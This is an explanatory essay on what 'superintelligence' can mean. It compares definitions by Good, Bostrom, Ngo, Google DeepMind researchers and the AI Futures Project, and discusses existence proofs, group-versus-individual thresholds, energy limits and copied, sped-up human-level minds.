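# What superintelligence can mean: which notions are coherent and which have existence proofs

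## What "superintelligence" compares, and what an existence proof shows

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than human beings. Nearly all present discussion concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), a general AI system of that kind, though the term could also apply to an intellect in living tissue. Writers use it for very different things, including a machine about as able as one person but copied a million times, a system that outdoes a large company or all of humanity, a mind as far above people as people are above apes, and an agent that does the best that mathematics or physics permits. Each notion raises three separate questions: whether the description makes sense, whether anything that already exists shows such a thing to be possible, and whether anybody is likely to build it.

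The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would need to make no further inventions, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*).

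The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) uses "superintelligence" for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that is now standard, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require breadth, which excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it performs well only at chess. They leave open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience.

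### The blanks in the definitions

All of these formulas are comparisons, and each lacks some of what a comparison needs. One gap concerns whom the machine has to beat. Good's "any man however clever" refers to individuals, so the machine must outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, but not a university or a foreign ministry. "Humans", in Bostrom's 2014 wording, could mean typical people, the ablest people, or people working together. The comparator is the people a system has to surpass, with the time and tools they are allowed. No claim about superintelligence has a definite meaning without one.

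The choice matters to Good's own argument. By Bostrom's figures, a new computer chip took about 400 engineers in the late 1990s. A machine that far surpassed each of those engineers might still fall short of all 400 working together. It then could not design better chips than people do, unless it ran in many copies or worked much faster. So to conclude that a machine better than any man would design better machines, Good needs a premise about groups that his definition does not supply.

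The comparison also depends on which tasks count. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, lists difficulties that already arise with the term "human-level". Must the machine match people at anything they can earn money by, or only at mental work? Does daydreaming count? If AI systems took nearly every job because they were cheap, while doing the work rather worse, would they have reached human level? A test based on jobs lost gives absurd results, because almost everyone used to work in farming and farm machinery would have passed the test long ago. Bostrom's "virtually all" lets a machine with a few odd weaknesses qualify, which Good's "all" does not, but it leaves open how many weaknesses the machine can have.

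The definitions don't specify how much time or what tools the humans have. Someone doing sums in their head loses to a pocket calculator, but with a pencil and a week they can match it on any particular sum. A chess master loses to a good chess engine, but will mostly draw if allowed to consult a copy of it. Richard Ngo's (t,n)-AGI measure specifies the number of people, *n*, and how long they work, *t*.

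Finally, "far", "much" and "greatly" do not specify a degree. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. A weakly superhuman system beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin, and an optimal one cannot be outperformed. Applying these grades still requires knowing what "better" means, and it has several meanings. *Superintelligence 5*, another post on the book, gives the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom's division into speed, collective and quality superintelligence roughly follows these three meanings.

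Current usage doesn't specify any of this. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the word in their names. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, includes machine-based systems of any ability that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it covers spam filters.

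### Six levels

The following levels differ mainly in their comparator.

| Level | Comparator | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow superhuman ability | Every human | Outperforms them in one domain, such as chess, without comparable ability elsewhere |
| Human-level general intelligence (AGI) | One person, typical or expert | Is about as able across most cognitive tasks |
| Group-level capability | A large, organised group of experts | Does what they can do together |
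| Species-level capability | All of humanity, working together for a set time | Does what they could do |
| A mind of a better kind | People, in any number | Does intellectual work that they cannot do in practice |
| Physically limited capability | None; the laws of physics set the mark | Does the most that given matter, energy, space and time allow |

The rows do not form a strict order. A chess engine is superhuman but far from general, and a mind qualitatively better than a human's need not be more productive than eight billion people working for a century.

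"Species-level" can mean as capable as the whole human species acting together, or it can mean a gap like the one between two species. Vinge meant the second when he wrote that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. A gap of that kind doesn't require one individual to outdo the whole of the other species at every task. One person lost in a forest for a day will gather less food than a whole population of chimpanzees, but no number of chimpanzees could follow a proof in geometry. From here on, species-level capability means what all of humanity could do working together for a set time, and the gap between species is covered under minds of a better kind.

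### When a notion is coherent

A notion is coherent if it specifies what would count as an instance, gives a definite answer in clear cases, and does not contradict itself. Some descriptions of superintelligence do not meet even this low standard.

Words like "every" and "always" can make a definition of superintelligence contradictory. No player can win every game of chess, for example, because if two copies of it played each other, at least one would fail to win. A player that never gets a worse result than it could force from its position involves no such contradiction. Good's definition, read literally, has the same flaw in a minor way, because no machine can far surpass a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, where a careful adult can always force a draw. Yudkowsky avoids this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Bostrom's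 "virtually all" also avoids it, but less precisely.

Other descriptions fail because nobody could recognise a machine that fit them. One that people sometimes use is a machine with an IQ of 1,000. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with the mean set at 100 and the standard deviation usually set at 15. A score of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the mean, where there are no people to compare the machine with, so nobody could infer from the score what the machine could do.

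Having vague boundaries is a less serious fault. There may be no fact about whether a system that writes excellent programs but cannot plan a dinner is "human-level". The notion is still usable as long as other cases are clear. A pocket calculator is clearly not human-level, and a system that does every kind of mental work as well as a competent adult clearly is.

A coherent notion may still describe something impossible. We could recognize a perpetual-motion machine, such as a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill without fuel, but physics forbids it. Something possible may also be unlikely. Concorde proved that passengers can fly faster than sound, carrying them from 1976 to 2003, but no airline has replaced it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his failed forecast doesn't make his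 definition less coherent or the machine less possible.

### What an instance proves

The number 2 is enough to prove that some even number is prime. Outside mathematics, an actual instance of something proves that it is possible, and no argument from principle can overturn that. An existence proof does not show that the thing is easy, near, or achievable by a given method.

Birds are the standard example of an existence proof. Long before 1903, they showed that bodies heavier than air can fly under their own power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the comparison against people who expect AI to be far off because the brain is complex or mysterious. A doubter could have made the same argument about flight, since nobody understood how birds soar long distances without flapping, or how they keep steady and steer. Engineers built aeroplanes anyway, with rigid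 wings and propellers, which no bird has. The comparison answers the doubter, but it gives the enthusiast only limited support, because birds showed that flight was possible without showing engineers how to build a flying machine. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. That may be true, but the existence of brains is not evidence for it.

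The Sun is a harsher case because its method does not carry over at all. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and added that if they do, the dream of controlling this energy on Earth comes a little nearer. He was right about the stars, and the Sun proves that fusion can give power steadily for billions of years. But the Sun holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which takes about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of it, and even at the centre a cubic metre yields only some 300 watts. Nobody can build a power station that way. Most reactor designers use the heavy hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium instead. Some confine this fuel with magnets and heat it to more than 100 million degrees, against about 15 million in the Sun's core, while others compress it with lasers. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered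 2.05 megajoules to a fusion target that released 3.15, the first time a target had released more energy than the lasers delivered to it. Firing the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The Sun was already just as good a proof of fusion in 1920, so its existence could not be used to predict when this gain would come.

Carl Shulman argues in a set of slides that if evolution can produce a feature, that puts an upper bound on how hard the feature is to produce, and intelligent search should find it much easier than that bound. Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of natural intelligence should make engineers confident of matching it before long. Bostrom replied that engineers remain far behind evolution at self-repair and immune defence, so the bound may be well above what they can do now.

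The bound is also less firm than it looks, because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Evolution on Earth produced both sonar and human intelligence, but that doesn't show that the two are about equally difficult to produce. People could have been here to notice if sonar had never evolved, but not if intelligent life hadn't. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in 10³⁰, its inhabitants will find that intelligence evolved there, just as people on Earth do. We can therefore infer very little from its evolution here about how much luck was involved. The fact that it evolved still shows that intelligence is possible, but is weaker evidence that it isn't very hard to produce.

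An instance can also suggest what resources are sufficient. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The upper figure comes from multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, a hundred signals a second and about five bits a signal. The lower figure is Moravec's, scaled up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and Bostrom concluded that hardware equal to a brain would probably exist before 2025. The estimate covers only the hardware, not the program it would need, and it applies to computers only if silicon can do what neurons do.

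Humanity is trivially an instance of species-level capability, but not of a single mind with that capability. In 1998, Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he noted that you cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

### Extrapolations and derivations

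Much of what people offer as an existence proof of superintelligence is weaker evidence, either an extrapolation from an instance or a derivation from theory. The example of flight illustrates how the three differ.

The heaviest living birds that fly, the great bustards and their relatives, weigh up to about twenty kilograms. Extrapolating from sparrows, geese and bustards to a flying bird of twenty tonnes fails because of how lift and power scale with size. The lift on a wing is ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. A bustard ten times larger in every direction would weigh a thousand times as much but have only a hundred times the wing area, so it would have to fly √10, or about 3.2, times as fast to stay up. The power it needs rises with weight times speed (for the same ratio of lift to drag), so it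 would need about 3,200 times as much power but have only a thousand times as much muscle, which is too little to keep it in the air.

We can derive from the same formula that a twenty-tonne machine will fly if its engine has more power per kilogram than muscle. This is better than extrapolation because it shows where the trend in birds breaks down and what would overcome that limit. But until somebody flew a heavy aircraft, the conclusion was only as good as the theory and the assumptions about engines. The flight provided an instance, so the conclusion no longer depended on the derivation.

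The argument that something could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees is an extrapolation from an instance. Its strength depends on whether anything in the nature of minds limits intelligence the way the square-cube law limits the size of flying birds such as bustards. Claims about ideal agents are derivations, which can be rigorous and still be far from a working machine. A theorem that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1913 implies that a perfect strategy for chess exists, but nobody knows what it is. AIXI, the mathematically ideal general agent, is even further from a working machine because no computer could run it.

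## Definitions by number of people and length of time

The most direct way to give superintelligence a comparator is to state how many people a system must beat and how long those people may work. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, does this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, starting with one person. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. He illustrates the scale with examples:

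| Time the experts have | Tasks on which the system must beat most of them |
|---|---|
| One second | Trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, simple jobs in photo-editing software |
| One hour | Exams, short articles, most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient |
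| One day | Insightful essays, business deals, new apps, reviews of scientific papers |
| One month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| One year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks that longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always divide into subtasks that people can do without having the whole project in mind. He orders tasks by length because he expects staying coherent over long periods to be hard for machines, as it still is for people.

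A person who completes a task within a short time limit may have prepared for years. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, objected that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions that took him years to build. Byrnes suggested comparing the machine with a person who starts out knowing only what the internet repeats many times. Ngo replied that picking questions an expert has already studied is unfair, and that a month of original research is a one-month task. That seems right, but it means *t* has to include time spent learning. Another commenter pointed out that people need more than a year to become surgeons or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. A 1-year AGI might then do every existing job and still be unable to master a new one, so the scale probably does not end at one year.

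One value of *t* also has to cover very different kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months to years and whose results are easy to check. This doesn't make the systems 1-month AGIs, because the definition requires them to outperform people on most tasks of that length.

Ngo extends his definition from single experts to groups by adding a number of people. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which beats everyone alive working together on a task for a year. The word "any" also makes the test stricter, because a *t*-AGI has to beat most experts, while a (*t*,1)-AGI has to beat every individual, including the best in the world at each task.

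A bar with more people and more time is at least as high as one with less of both, assuming that only the quality of the result counts. For example, a system that beats every group of 1,000 people working for a year also beats every group of 100 working for a month, because the larger group could leave 900 members idle and stop after a month. When one bar has more people and another has more time, the definition doesn't rank them.

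### Other places to set the bar

Bostrom's 2014 book starts from a "human baseline", a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids then available in developed countries. *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading group's notes, lists the later milestones. At the "crossover", a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. It later matches all of human civilisation, and then reaches "strong superintelligence". Matching civilisation resembles Ngo's bar, but without a length of time. Bostrom also makes this comparison in single fields, such as hacking. *Superintelligence 8* explains that he credits a system with a "superpower" in a field only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world there.

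A much lower bar comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compare systems with individuals. They use five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

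The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, and a system that is both superhuman and general is an ASI. A machine would therefore count as an ASI if it were slightly better than the best individual at every task, even if any good team of five could beat it. A machine that outdid all of humanity would be placed at the same level, because the scale has no higher one.

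The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, also compares systems with individuals but requires a large lead. Its ASI is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure the distances, the forecasters find the share *p* of a population that the system outperforms and convert it into standard deviations, *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The condition is then

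*s*(ASI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

The median is at zero, so the ASI must be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human. In a profession of a thousand people, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the ASI must be about 9.3 above. In a profession of a million, the best is about 4.8 above, so the ASI must be about 14.3 above. To keep this threshold from depending on how many people do a job, the forecasters imagine training everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, to do it.

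This has much the same problem as an IQ of 1,000. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would be 14.3 standard deviations above the median. The forecasters suggest sampling as many people as necessary from parallel Earths. But human brains have a limited size and energy supply, so there may be a ceiling on how well any possible person could do a task. Every system above that ceiling would outperform the entire sample and get an infinite score, even if its lead were tiny.

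The gap is easier to measure where a task has its own unit, as chess does but most jobs don't. In chess, a gap in rating corresponds to an expected score. If a median grandmaster is at about 2,500 and the best human at about 2,850, the bar is 3,550, roughly where rating lists put the best engines. Even this comparison is rough, because those lists rate engines mostly from games against other engines.

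*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) changed Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence from outperforming individuals to outperforming groups. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the five levels. The paper defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A collective's performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". This matters for tasks like chess, at which a committee of thousands might play worse than its strongest member.

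They also give a more concrete threshold. An ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also do the work in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Groups of that size exist, such as whole research fields and large corporations.

| Definition | People to beat | Time they have | Their tools |
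|---|---|---|---|
| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | Everybody alive, working together | One year | Not stated |
| Parity with civilisation | All of humanity | Not stated | Those of 2014 |
| Superhuman general AI | Every individual | Not stated | Left open |
| ASI by the size of its lead | The best individual, by twice that person's lead over the median professional | Not stated | Those of the present |
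| ASI by expert group | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years, against about one for the system | Those of 2010 |

### Why person-years cannot rank the bars

Suppose the DeepMind group has 20,000 experts. Over ten years they do 200,000 person-years of work. In Ngo's definition, all of humanity works for one year, which comes to 8 billion person-years, or 40,000 times as much. Even so, whether Ngo's standard is higher depends on the task.

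Let *W* be the total work in a task, in person-years, and let *L* be the length, in years, of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. A group of *n* people needs at least *W*/*n* years and at least *L* years, however well they organise themselves. If they waste no effort on coordination, they need at most *W*/*n* + *L* years.

Interviewing everybody on Earth for an hour each takes 8 billion hours, or about 4 million person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. The interviews don't depend on one another, so *L* is only an hour. The 20,000 experts would need 200 years. Humanity could finish in two hours by splitting into pairs and taking turns as interviewer.

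Now take a research programme of twenty experiments. Each takes three months and depends on the result of the one before, so *L* is five years. If the total work is 20,000 person-years, the experts will finish within six years. Humanity will complete only four experiments in its year, unless it can start later experiments before the earlier results are in. It could do so if every experiment had just two possible results and people knew in advance which experiment should follow each result. There would then be about a million possible experiments, and humanity could run them all at once with some 7,600 people on each. In original research, people often cannot list the possible results in advance, so the extra people have to wait for each result.

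Many tasks fall between these two cases, and the ranking depends on how much extra people help. For coding, the AI Futures Project finds that its model roughly follows a square-root rule, so having 100 times as many workers helps about as much as making the original workers ten times as fast. Suppose that a group *k* times as large works *k*ᵃ times as fast. Humanity is 400,000 times as large as the expert group. If *a* = ½, humanity would do about 630 years of the experts' work in one year, and Ngo's bar would be much higher. The bars are equal when 400,000ᵃ = 10, or *a* ≈ 0.18. Leaving aside the difference in tools, Ngo's bar is therefore higher wherever extra people help even moderately. How much real groups gain from size is disputed.

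The two definitions also differ in whether they limit the machine's time. Ngo compares what people can do in a limited time with what an AI can do in any amount of time. Under this definition, read literally, a machine that took a thousand years to outdo one year of humanity's work would be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues exclude such a machine by requiring tenfold speed, and Ngo's definition would also exclude it if the AI had the same time limit as the people.

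### People with better tools

What people can do depends on their tools, which keep improving. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in a comparison may use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it is more informative to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

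If people may use any tool they can make, they could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the task. Genewein and colleagues raise this problem, and it affects every definition that gives a group a length of time. If humanity could build a system in five years, that system is not a (10 year, 8 billion)-AGI, however able it is, because humanity could spend five years building a copy and five using it. For any system that people can build, there is some *t* beyond which it no longer qualifies. Choosing a shorter *t* only postpones the problem, because a system might be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI today and stop being one when engineers learned to build its equal in six months, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

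The usual fix is to limit the group to the tools of a particular year. Genewein and colleagues choose 2010 and note that their group could not first build an ASI and then let it solve the task. History supports them, since a growing research field with better computers every year has not produced a system known to meet their threshold in the sixteen years since 2010. The definition also needs the ten-year limit, because people who start with 2010 technology can still invent things and might invent an ASI after several centuries.

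Other definitions use other baseline dates. The survey *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* defines AGI by how professionals performed in 2025. Bostrom fixed his human and civilisational baselines at their 2014 levels. If people get better at AI research, a system has to be more capable before its own work on improving itself outweighs theirs. This raises the crossover point, but the threshold for strong superintelligence stays the same. A system could then, unexpectedly, become strongly superintelligent while people were still doing most of the work of improving it.

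Using a fixed date keeps the threshold constant, but each year it becomes less useful for judging how a system compares with living people. In 2040, a system that meets the 2010 threshold might still do worse than a research group with 2040 tools. To find out whether people could compete with a system, we would need to compare it with people using the latest tools, including other AI systems.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", which needs no date. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This closes the loophole of humans building an ASI first, because the humans in the comparison already have the system. A weak system such as a pocket calculator cannot pass, because people using a calculator do far better than the calculator alone.

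They reject the definition for two reasons. First, it may set a much higher standard, because people might still add something to AI systems that are already far more capable than any human group. Second, the name is misleading, because even if people could add no cognitive work, somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. Tasks that depend on what people want raise a related difficulty. A machine might plan a city better than every living planner and still do better after asking the residents where they would like the park. It would then fail to meet the definition, although the residents had contributed only their preferences.

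### A humanity that has never worked together

A commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* objected that 8 billion people cannot in practice collaborate on one task for a year. Besides the difficulty of organising a test, nobody knows what such a group could do, because none has ever existed. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its height, equal to one in 20,000 people alive today, and took eight years to reach the Moon. We can infer little from it about what everyone on Earth could do in one year.

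Ngo doesn't specify whether "working together" means the cooperation people would actually manage or perfect coordination. With realistic cooperation, 8 billion people might spend most of the year disputing who should be in charge, so the bar could be quite low. With perfect coordination, everybody does the most useful thing at every moment, and the bar is very high. But somebody would have to know what the most useful thing was, and working that out may be the hardest part of the task.

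His notion still applies clearly in some cases. A chatbot that can only write short essays fails on either reading. A system that in one week produced working designs for fusion power stations, cures for most cancers and a full account of how the brain develops would pass on any reasonable reading. Nobody could classify the wide range of systems in between.

Genewein and colleagues also assume good coordination, but among a much smaller group. Large companies and research fields have spent decades on single problems, so their records give at least a rough idea of what 20,000 experts can do in ten years. The records probably understate it, because real companies are not especially well coordinated.

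### What counts as most tasks

All of these definitions need to specify which tasks are included, and those that use "most" or "virtually all" also need a way of counting them. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 tests. If an examiner splits each of the ten failed tests into ten smaller ones, and the system fails all of those, it has passed 90 of 190 and no longer succeeds at most tasks, even though its abilities have not changed.

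Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make a system general, what share of them it must pass, and whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent even though each person fails at some things. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. It is easier to show that a system is not general than to show that it is, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

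A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called the phrase "virtually all" useless without a number. They compared it to predicting when a spaceship will go "almost" as fast as light, when 99 per cent of that speed is much harder to reach than 98. The project's model does specify that its ASI could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, while outperforming the best human by the required margin, if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This threshold is definite, but it ties the meaning of superintelligence to the US labour market.

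The survey's definition of AGI is stricter about breadth. A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of economically useful non-physical tasks, and in every mainly non-physical occupation, so doing well at accounting can't make up for failing at law.

Other definitions are based on abilities instead of jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across a set of cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes a list of abilities, and finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. A system's percentile means little unless enough people have been tested on the same tasks.

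*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts a fixed set of tasks into families. A system covers a family if its average score there reaches a set threshold, and its generality depends on the share of families it covers. Splitting one task into ten variants therefore makes little difference to a system's generality, because all ten stay in the same family. Someone still has to decide how to divide the tasks into families.

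Some of the trouble comes from treating generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the five levels of performance because that scheme classes a system as either narrow or general. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several levels instead. This avoids a single arbitrary cut-off, but each level still needs a list of tasks.

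### Which definitions survive

Superhuman general AI, the top level defined by Morris and colleagues, is the easiest standard to apply because testers can compare a system with real individuals. It is coherent once the tasks and the rules for using tools are specified. But it is too low for what Ngo means by superintelligence, and for what Genewein and colleagues mean, because a team may beat a system that no individual can.

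The DeepMind group threshold is also coherent, and it is the most complete of the definitions that use groups. It specifies people, time, tools and speed, but it still needs a list of tasks. Its numbers are arbitrary, since there is no important difference between 10,000 experts and 30,000, or between 2010 and 2012, but an arbitrary threshold can still give definite answers.

Ngo's definition works if it specifies a date for the tools and a time limit for the machine, but only as a description of clear cases. Bostrom's definition, parity with civilisation, also needs a length of time. The definition by the size of a lead works for tasks with a natural unit. For other tasks, it fails above the human range, where it has to apply. The definition by human obsolescence is coherent for tasks with an objective score, but it fails where people's own preferences are part of the task.

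Existing groups provide some evidence that the DeepMind threshold can be reached. The world has several million researchers, and with present tools they can probably achieve more in a decade, on most problems, than 20,000 experts could with the tools of 2010. These researchers are not an example of an ASI, because they are not an artificial system and nobody has shown that they could work ten times as fast on problems with long chains of steps. No human group can meet Ngo's bar, since no group of people can outdo everybody alive working together.

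None of these definitions requires a single mind or a new kind of thinking. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A machine no more capable than one human expert might therefore meet their threshold if enough copies ran fast enough and worked together well.

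## Human-level minds, copied and sped up

On one view, a superintelligence doesn't have to think better than a person. Once engineers have a machine that thinks as well as one competent person, they can speed it up and copy it until it outperforms any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, and find it hard to argue that together they would not amount to an ASI.

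Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a short encyclopaedia entry by Pablo, defines the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A mind that thinks like a person at a thousand times the rate meets the speed definition even if it achieves nothing, because that definition specifies a process. The collective definition specifies a result, so a million copies of one person would qualify only if they achieved far more together than existing institutions do.

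Bostrom's simplest example of a sped-up mind is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. This is correct, because a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which the emulation would get through in 8.8 hours. Bostrom overstates how long a dropped teacup would seem to fall to the 10,000-fold mind. He says several hours, but a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes.

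### From the brain to a machine

All of this assumes a machine at human level, and the human brain is an existence proof that one is possible. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, according to *Synapses*, a 2022 review of the brain's energy use. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives its power as about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day. General intelligence can therefore fit into an object of that size and run on that much power. But the brain needs years of teaching. Someone who grew up without language would not do physics, so the 1.4 kilograms holds the ability to learn from a culture and a small part of what that culture knows.

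The brain is not a machine that anybody built, and getting from one to the other takes four further claims:

1. The brain's abilities come from physical processes.
2. A computer can imitate the processes that matter closely enough.
3. Anything that does the same processing can solve the same problems, whatever it is made of.
4. People can build and power a computer large enough to do it.

The argument assumes that the mind is physical, so someone who believes otherwise can reject it. The evidence supports the assumption, because damage to particular parts of the brain takes away particular abilities, such as speech.

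The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the mind is physical but denies that a computer can imitate it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist of following those rules. He suggests that it depends on new, uncomputable physics involved in the collapse of the quantum wave function. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules their own brain follows. AI systems running on ordinary digital chips also do original mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite, for example, a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written for the proof-checking program Lean. If Penrose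 answered that these systems understand nothing, his argument would no longer limit what they can do.

If Penrose were right, engineers might still build a device that used the same physics. But quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so if the device's mind depended on such a state, nobody could duplicate that mind.

Alexander Lerchner, who worked on the DeepMind paper, doubts that processing alone is enough. He argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts unless an agent with experiences connects its symbols to the physical world. The paper illustrates this with a language model trained only on text from before Newton, which seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no person of that time could have done so either, since it took people more than two centuries after Newton, with many experiments and much new mathematics. Genewein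 and colleagues add that if this barrier did keep each system at human level, a large number of them might still amount to an ASI.

The claim about building and powering the computer is the easiest to doubt, because the brain's efficiency does not prove that silicon can be as efficient. The 2023 paper *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle but argues that, on the chips of the time, it would need far more energy than civilisation could supply. Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and drew 21 megawatts. If a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom estimated, Frontier equalled 17 to 17,000 brains and used between 1.2 kilowatts and 1.2 megawatts per brain.

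A million minds at fifty times human speed need as much computing as 50 million brains. On Frontier's hardware they would draw 62 gigawatts by the low estimate, about an eighth of average US electricity output, and 62 terawatts by the high estimate, about three times humanity's total energy use. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The objection also weakens with time, because Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If energy use fell as fast, it would drop about a thousandfold in five years.

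A few researchers think that even the high estimate is much too low. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, a speculative 2026 paper, cites an estimate that quantum effects in protein fibres might raise a neuron's processing from 10³ to 10¹³ operations a second. The whole brain would then perform about 10²⁴ operations a second, ten million times Bostrom's upper figure. These effects would have to survive in warm, wet tissue, but Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in neurons break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve impulse lasts a thousandth of a second.

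None of this requires the machine to be a brain emulation. An emulation works only if a simulation can behave like the brain without modelling individual atoms. A machine that works on different principles from the brain, as aeroplanes do from birds, does not depend on that.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of many human-like minds running at once is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He describes an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works on its own for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI systems could already read and write at about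 these speeds in 2024, taking a couple of seconds to read a page and about twenty to write one.

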